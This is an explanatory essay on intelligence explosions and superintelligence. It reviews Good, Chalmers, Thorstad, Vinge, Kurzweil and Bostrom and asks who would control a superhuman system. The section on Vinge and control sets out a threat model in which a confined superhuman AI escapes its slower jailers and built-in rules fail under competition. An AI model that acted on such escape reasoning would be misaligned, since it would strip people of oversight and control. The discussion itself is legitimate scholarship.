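# Collective superintelligence and the concentration of control in an intelligence explosion

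## What an intelligence explosion and a superintelligence are

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Most writers on the subject expect an intelligence explosion to produce a superintelligence, but either could happen without the other. Human researchers could build a superintelligence over many decades, and an explosion could stop well before AI reached that level.

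Until recently, few academics took much interest in the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found that most discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops, and suspected that academics had avoided the idea because it seemed speculative. Academic interest had grown by 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), has more than twenty authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build the most capable AI systems.

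### Good's argument

The usual source of the idea is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine does every intellectual task far better than any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
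3. So the machine designs machines better than any person can.
4. People designed this machine. A better designer can therefore design a machine better than this one.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to its successor.

Chalmers supplies the fourth step, which Good left unstated. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers tend to omit that condition. Chalmers ends the quotation just before it, as does *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

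Good also thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" seems more plausible today.

Chalmers restates the argument as a sequence of systems, each of which creates the next. If AI₀ stands for the creators of the first smarter-than-human system and AI₁ for the system itself, each later system must exceed the intelligence of its predecessor by at least the margin by which AI₁ exceeded AI₀. If every step succeeds, the sequence reaches superintelligence. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation gains 10 per cent on the one before,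 49 generations are enough.

### What has to be true for the loop to run

An intelligence explosion requires that design ability be what limits AI progress. If something else mostly limits AI research, better designers will not speed it up much. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, borrows an illustration from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. A laboratory of superhuman designers would likewise have to wait for its experiments to finish and for its suppliers to deliver chips.

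More intelligent people aren't always better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad points out that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at this kind of design. Chalmers addresses the problem by replacing intelligence with any ability that helps create systems with more of that same ability, such as programming. Programming ability would then explode, and other abilities would rise only as far as they correlate with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. His argument works only if programming is the bottleneck, so the point about Aghion's last tenth applies here too.

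Each improvement also has to make the next one possible. Chalmers describes how this could fail: a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Self-improvement would then continue forever, but the gains would compound to a total of only about 21 per cent.

Thorstad thinks something like this is the normal case, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity about every two years (Moore's law), but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen, so they had to use more labour and money. Chalmers expects the opposite for AI. He argues that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average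 person, but that this small difference enabled him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when many easy ideas had yet to be found, and that nobody has shown the difference in ability to be small.

Thorstad's argument is the stronger of the two, but his evidence does not settle the question either. All his examples involve human researchers facing increasingly hard problems, whereas in Good's loop the researchers also become better and more numerous as the problems get harder. Davidson and colleagues give the relevant condition, which is that progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output. This can be true even as ideas become harder to find, and finding out whether it is true requires measurement.

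Finally, physical inputs must not run out first. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten atoms wide, that dense circuits overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Davidson and colleagues accept that limits exist and estimate how far away they are in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They think that before hitting the limits, AI systems could raise effective compute by about 13 factors of ten through better software, another 6 through better chip designs, and another 5 through building more chips on Earth. These are rough guesses about technology that does not exist, but they would have to be far too high for physics to stop the process near the human level.

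More compute may still add little intelligence. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A fixed gain in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers concedes that for nearly any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails. It therefore matters what a faster or slower curve would let a system do, as well as what shape the curve has.

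### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, combines three yearly trends in AI: 1.5 times more computing power per dollar, 2.5 times more investment, and algorithms 3 times more efficient. Multiplied and rounded down, these make effective compute grow about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The growth is exponential as long as this rate holds.

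In hyperbolic growth, the rate of growth rises with the quantity itself, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The table compares this series with two others, showing how many months have passed when each doubling is complete.

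| Doublings completed | Size | Doubling time constant (24 months) | Doubling time 24, 12, 8, 6 … | Doubling time 24, 12, 6, 3 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 72 | 44 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 96 | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 54.8 | 46.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 240 | 70.3 | 47.95 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | never | 48 |

With a constant doubling time of two years, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years. In Yudkowsky's series it arrives a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, when the quantity becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Exponential growth follows dI/dt = kI, where I is the quantity and k is a constant, and its solution is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth follows dI/dt = kI², which differs only in the exponent. Its solution is I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t), where I₀ is the starting size, and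 the denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(kI₀). With a starting size of 1 and a singularity at 48 months, this formula gives exactly the last column of the table.

Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves make a growth curve vertical. In the fourth column they shrink at every step, so growth is faster than exponential, but the months still add up without limit and the curve never becomes vertical. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that recent models have neglected this class of growth. He focuses on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to make. If that time is fixed, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, so their finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is. The curve can have a vertical asymptote only if the generation time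 falls rapidly towards zero. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years. As long as delays like these remain, growth could be extremely fast without the curve ever becoming vertical.

An intelligence explosion will not reach a mathematical singularity, because nothing physical becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the growth curve into an S long before the asymptote. Human population shows the danger of extrapolating hyperbolic growth. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth gave an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI, and its early part looks the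 same whether it flattens slightly above the human level or a millionfold above it.

Yudkowsky's series is about speed. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which the same thinking happens faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the thinking gets better, and notes that either could occur without the other. Both can also occur without a mathematical singularity, although people commonly use the word "singularity" for all three. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who made the word popular, gave it two other meanings.

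### How far above human a superintelligence must be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A program that is superhuman at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect consists of or how far it must exceed humans. Chalmers tried to be more definite by requiring a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, but no one has a scale for measuring that distance.

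Genewein and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to picture. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI must reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group had 20,000 experts, the system would have to improve on 200,000 person-years of work in about one year.

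Genewein and colleagues write that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, much as many copies of one language model serve different users today. Comparing such a system with one person would be like comparing a workforce with one employee, and almost any workforce would do better. They set the threshold for ASI above the best that people can do, whether through one genius or a team of the ideal size, because they would rather not decide what counts as an individual and what counts as a collective.

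Their imaginary experts are also limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010, because what people can do depends on their tools. Without this limit, a group of experts could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. On this scheme, a system that merely matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would sit somewhere between AGI and ASI, although many people would already call it superintelligent.

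The higher bar also reveals a weakness in Good's argument. Good compares his machine with any one person, but large organisations design modern AI systems, drawing on decades of other people's results. A machine could be cleverer than every individual in such an organisation and still do worse than all of them working together. The fourth step would then fail, and the machine could not yet improve on itself unaided. A system that meets the standard of Genewein and colleagues avoids this problem, though a million copies of a less capable machine might together meet that standard too.

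Good expected such a machine to be "ultraparallel", with a great many processes running at once, though he still wrote of one machine, according to a line reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his remarks. His proviso about docility raised the question of control, but he did not take it further. Sixty years later, it is still unclear whether superhuman intelligence would be one mind or would arise among many people, machines or copies working together, and who would decide what it does. These are separate questions, since a single company could own a million cooperating agents, and a single mind could answer to a parliament or to nobody.

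## What Vinge and Kurzweil meant by the singularity

Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the moment when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and people can no longer foresee what comes next. Ray Kurzweil used it for a period in which technology improves so fast that people without enhancements cannot keep up. Kurzweil thinks this period is the late, fast stage of a process that has been speeding up since life began. He treats superhuman intelligence as one product of that process, whereas Vinge treats it as the cause of the singularity.

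Vinge and Kurzweil both quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, said that ever-faster technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suspects that von Neumann meant only ordinary progress. Vinge thinks that without superhuman minds, people would get a glut of inventions that they never properly absorbed. Kurzweil's use of the term is closer to von Neumann's.

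### Vinge's four paths

Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He presented his essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993, and Vinge lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks "wake up" together with the people who use them.
- The connection between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
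- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Every path except the biological one depends on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge noticed that people who talked about superhuman intelligence usually pictured an AI project, and he wanted them to take intelligence amplification as seriously. This means raising human ability through computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought it was probably easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. Even in 1993, he guessed, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.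 He also wanted researchers to design office networks that would make a group more capable than its members, treating the group as a "combination organism" that needed its own rules of order. Of the approaches he listed, the internet was developing fastest, and he thought people vastly underestimated it.

In a 2010 talk, also called *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge no longer listed biology as a separate path. He had added one called Digital Gaia, in which people put tiny networked sensors, processors and motors into nearly every object and into themselves (Vinge, 2010). In another talk under the same title, Vinge (2011) contrasted this with the server farms that most people imagine when they think of large computer systems. In Digital Gaia, each object would be able to identify and locate itself, and to pass messages through its neighbours to anywhere in the connected world. The objects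 themselves would hold the data, making it easier to keep up to date, and together they might store more than the server farms could.

### Why Vinge thinks prediction fails

Vinge's argument compares how fast animals, people and machines can solve problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which has to test every change in the real world. People can imagine the result of an action and drop a bad idea without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expects machines to run such simulations much faster still, and he thinks their world would differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of the animals. Science-fiction writers were the first to have trouble imagining what would follow. They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to something unknowable within decades, which Vinge describes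 as "an opaque wall across the future".

Faster thinking is less important here than better thinking. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also think better, in a way he finds hard to describe. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce one human insight. Chalmers later made the same distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion.

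Vinge remarks in passing that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind made of many simpler parts. Some of the parts might be about as capable as a person. Such minds could exchange information far faster than speech allows, and copy and merge pieces of themselves. Vinge wonders whether the line between self and others would then depend on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between two parts. He thinks ordinary ideas of good and evil might no longer apply, because they assume separate, lasting minds that communicate slowly.

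To test these ideas, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open argument followed on the Extropians email list.

Hanson had already pointed out that July, in an email headed *Re: The Singularity*, that predictions always get harder the further ahead they reach. Anyone who claims that prediction breaks down at one special date therefore needs a further argument. Vinge's argument is that the minds that drive events change at that date. But this works only if lesser minds cannot predict greater ones, and that isn't quite true. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney observed that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that lice and cockroaches have thrived by living near us. These creatures have a crude understanding of people, but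 they are right about the few things that matter to them. People might predict superhuman minds in the same limited way.

In his reply to the commentators, Vinge retreated to two claims, that technology would plausibly create superhuman intelligence if progress continued, and that the progress which followed would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson found this hard to object to. He later complained that it was too loose to discuss, since it seemed to say only that big changes will happen when superhumans arrive. Hanson is right that the softer claim no longer supports the idea of an opaque wall. But it still matters for control, because people who understand progress less well than before are less able to supervise it.

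Michael Lorrey, who took part in the same exchange as Finney and colleagues, proposed the word "horizon", because people see further as they become more intelligent and the limit of what they can understand always moves ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it this way, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. It would be odd to describe a four-cell embryo's growth into a child as the embryo seeing further than before.

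Hanson also doubted that faster processors would bring explosive change. He noted that economic progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without speeding progress up much. Finney answered that computers still did only a small part of the world's thinking, and that the effect would show once they did most of it. Hanson replied that growth at the pace of computing power might mean a doubling about every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but slower than the change "in the blink of an eye" that Vinge had described.

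### Vinge on control

Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Vinge thinks such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He gives three reasons why its makers could not avoid this problem.

Vinge argues that the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a country which forbids it merely lets another get there first. He also rejects the engineer Eric Drexler's view that people could confine a superhuman system and safely examine its results. He compares the system to a person locked in a house, with a thin data connection to jailers who think a million times more slowly. One week for the jailers would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge thinks building rules into the machine would fail too, because any rules strict enough to work would make it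 less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

Two of these three arguments depend on rivalry, so they would be much weaker if one developer had a long lead or if all the serious developers agreed to the same limits. The argument about confinement does not depend on rivalry, but it does assume that the confined AI wants to get out and that the people confining it act on what it tells them.

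Vinge also worried about humans with amplified minds. He had hoped that amplification would be the safe approach, because people could take part in it, but concluded that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He reasoned that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He also expected automation to leave the truly productive work to an ever smaller and more elite part of humanity, even before the singularity.

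Twelve years later, in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he thought could happen, among other ways, as the chaotic climax of an arms race. He said nobody could ban secret military research on amplification, so governments and researchers should encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit from it. His reasons were partly democratic, but he also thought that humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person, and that technology could draw on this wisdom step by step.

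Vinge doesn't explain what would keep access to amplification wide. His own argument about competition suggests it might not stay wide, since anyone who gains an advantage from amplification has a reason to withhold it from others.

Vinge had long compared the singularity to the rise of human beings among the animals, but in 2010 he preferred to compare it to the Cambrian explosion, the sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago. He thought many kinds of mind might appear in a similar way within decades. He left open whether all the possible kinds would come to exist or whether the "first-movers" would block the rest. He added that people and their near-term enhancements are also a kind of first-mover, so they might influence how events begin. He also thought the new minds might want to keep ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster.

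### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, an inventor and computer scientist, reaches superhuman intelligence by extrapolating trends. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An evolutionary process uses the results of one stage to produce the next.
2. Better tools make the next stage arrive sooner, so progress speeds up.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
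4. Any single method eventually reaches its limits. Growth under that method follows an S-shaped curve: slow, then fast, then flat.
5. A new method then takes over, and growth in the wider technology continues.

Kurzweil counts both biological evolution and technology as such processes. Computers are his main example. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he recalls that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas by 2004 computers worked out many details of their successors. He lists five methods of computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law describes.

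The mathematics is simple. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the money spent on computing. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing that people buy. If N is constant, then dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If N itself grows exponentially at rate a, the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(at)W, and its solution is

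W = W₀ exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. The formula Kurzweil prints at this step instead has the square of time in the exponent, so it grows more slowly. The curve he fits to his data, however, is a true double exponential.

A double exponential stays finite at every date, so this model contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil accepts this and writes that the growth looks vertical only from the limited point of view of people today.

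Kurzweil compared how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, across 49 calculators and computers. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy one human brain's worth of computing around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. Nobody knows the capacity of a brain, but with yearly doubling, a tenfold error in his estimate would move either date by little more than three years.

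### Objections to Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil also claims that progress in general is speeding up. He says the rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. (He seems to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. Smooth compounding gives about 15,000.) His evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against how long the next event took to arrive, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line.

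An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself. He replies that the line does not depend on his choice, and shows fifteen lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events on such lists into 28 milestones and found the same pattern.

This reply doesn't remove the bias, because people in the present wrote all the lists. If an event happened 1,000 years ago and its successor has also happened, the gap between them must be shorter than 1,000 years, so every point on the chart must lie below a diagonal line. Anyone who lists recent events in more detail than ancient ones will put most points fairly near that diagonal, whether or not progress is speeding up. The chart's last gap is the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. If the trend had continued, the next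 gap should have been shorter, but about fourteen more years had passed by the time the book came out, and the chart showed no new event.

The computing data are much better evidence, since they measure something definite. Critics say that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does when rabbits spread through a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that this happens to each method but not to computing as a whole, because a new method has already replaced the old one four times. He expected chip makers to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 and then build circuits in three dimensions. The four replacements show that a new method can take over, but they don't guarantee that a fifth will arrive on time, and they all come from one technology. Thorstad's figures on drug research come from the same kind of calculation in a field where costs rose.

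Kurzweil accepted that more hardware would not produce intelligence by itself. His favourite solution was to copy the design of the human brain, eventually by sending microscopic robots through it around 2030. He also expected computers to learn by reading the world's literature during the 2010s, which is closer to how developers now train language models.

Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously. In 2005 he imagined a law under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential growth in hardware would then bring only linear gains, like those Thorstad reports. Under the same law, Kurzweil's double-exponential growth in hardware would bring ordinary exponential gains, but with the numbers he fitted to his data, the rate would settle at about 1.2 per cent a year, slower than the world economy usually grows. Kurzweil's case therefore depends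 heavily on how capability responds to computing power, which his curves do not measure.

Kurzweil's dated forecasts were more reliable on computing hardware than on how soon people would wear it. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would write displays directly onto our retinas. In 2011, Vinge named the smartphone as the most spectacular progress in intelligence amplification and was still hoping for widespread head-up displays. Kurzweil also expected supercomputers to match a human brain by 2010, which he estimated would take 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations a second). In July 2010 Vinge said only that "we are into petaflops computing". If that meant a single petaflop, Kurzweil's forecast was about four years too early at his own rate of growth.

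### The merger with machines and the date 2045

Kurzweil expects people to become part of the superhuman intelligence. He divides history into six epochs, and the singularity begins with the fifth, in which human intelligence merges with technology. Billions of microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would extend its abilities. The machine part of a person's mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. If the machine part began at a thousandth of the whole, it would catch up with the biological part after about ten years and be a thousand times more powerful after twenty.

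This is why Kurzweil worries less than Vinge about prediction. He thinks people can say meaningful things about the new intelligence because it will grow out of human civilisation, though he admits he still finds this difficult after decades of thought. Finney's butterflies give his view some support. But the merger of humans and machines supports it less than he thinks, because a mind that goes from one-thousandth machine to a thousand parts machine for each part human may have little in common with the person it started from. Vinge's point about the embryo applies here.

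Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045, a date he keeps in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He bases the date on how much computing he expects the world to have by then, so it doesn't depend on a particular event such as a machine becoming conscious. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy about as much computing as all human brains perform. The world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount, so the machine intelligence built in a single year would have about a billion times the power of all human intelligence today. He forecasts human-level AI much earlier, at the end of the 2020s.

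Kurzweil says little about who would be in charge. In 2001 he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that the belief that people could always pull the plug was an illusion. He still expected superhuman intelligences to use a trivial part of their power to serve people who chose to remain unenhanced, because they would continue human civilisation and revere their biological origins. That is a hope about their values, and he gives no mechanism that would secure it. In his 2005 book, he warns that the singularity will also make people better at acting on their destructive inclinations.

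### Whether cheap computing means wide access

*The Singularity Is Near* replies to critics who fear that only the rich will have the new technology. It argues that new technologies start out expensive, but exponential progress soon makes them almost free. Kurzweil gave his favourite example in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). As a student at MIT, he shared with everyone else a computer that filled half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. The computer in a 2009 mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computing. He expected another billionfold gain in 25 years.

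Prices did fall that far, and ordinary people gained a great deal. But prices also fell for the largest buyers. A company that spends $10 billion on computing gets ten million times as much as a person who spends $1,000, and it still does after prices have fallen a billionfold. If computing per dollar doubles every year, the person needs about 23 years to reach what the company has today. Faster growth would shorten the wait but leave the ratio unchanged. Kurzweil's model includes rising spending as one of the causes of growth, so it gives no reason to expect the large spenders to stop.

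How much a delay in getting a technology matters depends on what the technology is used for. A medicine that was the best available twenty years ago still cures people, and Kurzweil's argument is strong for goods of that kind. But in a war, a market or an election, success depends on being ahead of the other side. Kurzweil also writes that once scientists become a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster, they will make a century of progress in an hour. At that speed, a group that gets access one day late has missed 2,400 years of progress.

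The price of computing does not determine who owns the best systems either. Kurzweil describes how his team spent years training a computer to recognise speech, after which any personal computer could download the result in seconds. Copying the program costs almost nothing in his example, but the public can download it only if its owner offers it. Even if computing were nearly free, a company or a government could keep its best system to itself, or sell answers without releasing the program.

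### The two accounts compared

| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, by any of several paths | Many technologies improve at an accelerating rate, and people merge with machines |
| Unit of intelligence | A machine, an amplified person, a network with its users, or a mass of small devices | A civilisation of people and machines, whose members can join and separate |
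| Speed | Perhaps under 100 hours, though he hopes for years | Smooth growth over decades, with 2045 as the marker |
| Predictability | Progress becomes "qualitatively less understandable" | Difficult to describe, but possible |
| Place of humans | Anything from extinction to becoming their own successors | Most of their intelligence becomes machine intelligence, and machines serve those who stay as they are |
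| Who holds power | Open: an amplified elite, the first-movers or the new minds themselves | Mostly unaddressed, with low prices expected to spread access |

Vinge lists the scenario in Kurzweil's 2005 book as an example of a soft takeoff, the kind he could be hopeful about. They disagree most about power. Vinge treats competition as the force that drives the singularity and makes it dangerous, while Kurzweil treats it mainly as a source of innovation.

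### Whether either of them imagined a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that for decades people have presented the singularity as "a single, titanic mind" that raises itself to godlike intelligence and concentrates all thinking in one place. They cite Vinge for the word "singularity" and Kurzweil's 2005 book for the godlike mind. They think the next intelligence explosion will instead be social and involve people as well as machines.

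This description of Vinge is mostly wrong. One of his four paths is a single computer that wakes up, but another is a network that wakes up together with its users, and he complained in 1993 that people thought too much about AI projects. In the same essay, he proposed chess teams made up of humans and computers. Evans and colleagues call such mixtures of people and machines "centaurs" and treat them as part of their alternative. When Vinge ranked the possible outcomes in the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues, he put a very sudden takeoff through finely distributed systems first. Second was that software engineers would fail to manage complexity and there would be no singularity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a scenario in which the internet comes to life. He did not list a separate artificial mind among the outcomes.

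Vinge did not predict a single mind, though some of what he wrote gives that reading limited support. He speaks of networks waking up, which suggests that many parts become one thing. The prisoner in his locked-house example is a single mind, and so is the machine in the passage he quotes with approval from Good. His "first-movers" might leave room for only a few kinds of mind. But he expected even a single strongly superhuman mind to have many capable parts.

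The charge by Evans and colleagues fits Kurzweil somewhat better, though not in the way they put it. To show what superhuman intelligence could do, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today. He writes that a million machines could become one and then separate again. His future is full of enhanced individuals, and its merger of people with technology is almost exactly the entanglement with human beings that Evans and colleagues recommend. In his sixth epoch, intelligence spreads out from Earth until it fills the universe, rather than collapsing into a point.

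But Kurzweil tends to speak of all this intelligence as one substance that belongs to one civilisation. He measures it on one scale, saying that our civilisation's intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. Evans and colleagues object that intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relations between minds, so no single number can measure how far one system is above another. That objection applies to Kurzweil, and would apply even if he had predicted a billion separate minds. He also says almost nothing about disagreement. In one of his imagined dialogues, a character from 2048 is asked about the difference between human and machine knowledge and answers that "we like to think of it as one civilization".

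Evans and colleagues add that picturing the singularity as a single mind leads governments towards policies to prevent a technology that may never exist. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil recommended such a policy. Vinge thought prevention would fail on every path to the singularity, and that distributed systems of many small devices could produce the most sudden takeoff of all.

Vinge never says how anyone would tell that a network and its users had become superhumanly intelligent. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that this had already happened, because companies build airliners that no single person fully understands. In his view, superhuman intelligence had existed since people began to cooperate through language, money and law. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said much the same and dated the event to several centuries earlier.

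## What makes a group a collective superintelligence

None of the people who build Sullivan's airliners could build one alone. Whether they are superintelligent as a group depends on what they are compared with. If a group only has to outperform one person, a good pub-quiz team qualifies. Bostrom's definition sets a much higher standard, which no group that exists today meets.

### Bostrom's three forms

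Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. The encyclopedia entries EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* give his definitions:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
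- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

Bostrom thinks a collective is especially good at problems that divide into parts its members can work on separately. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. Companies already divide work this way. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of people working together could write an operating system in one minute.

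Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and each takes a person one hour. If the steps are independent, 1,000 people finish in an hour. If each step needs the result of the one before, they take 1,000 hours, the same as one person. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person finishes in an hour either way.

A collective also has to spend time communicating. Ten people form 45 pairs, whereas 1,000 people form 499,500, so a large group cannot let everyone consult everyone else. Managers, departments and written procedures reduce the number of conversations, but information gets lost as it passes through them.

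For these reasons, *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. The post considers one exception, that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but answers that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. However, the system can only try approaches it is able to think of, and running it 1,000 times faster would not remove a blind spot that a second mind might not share.

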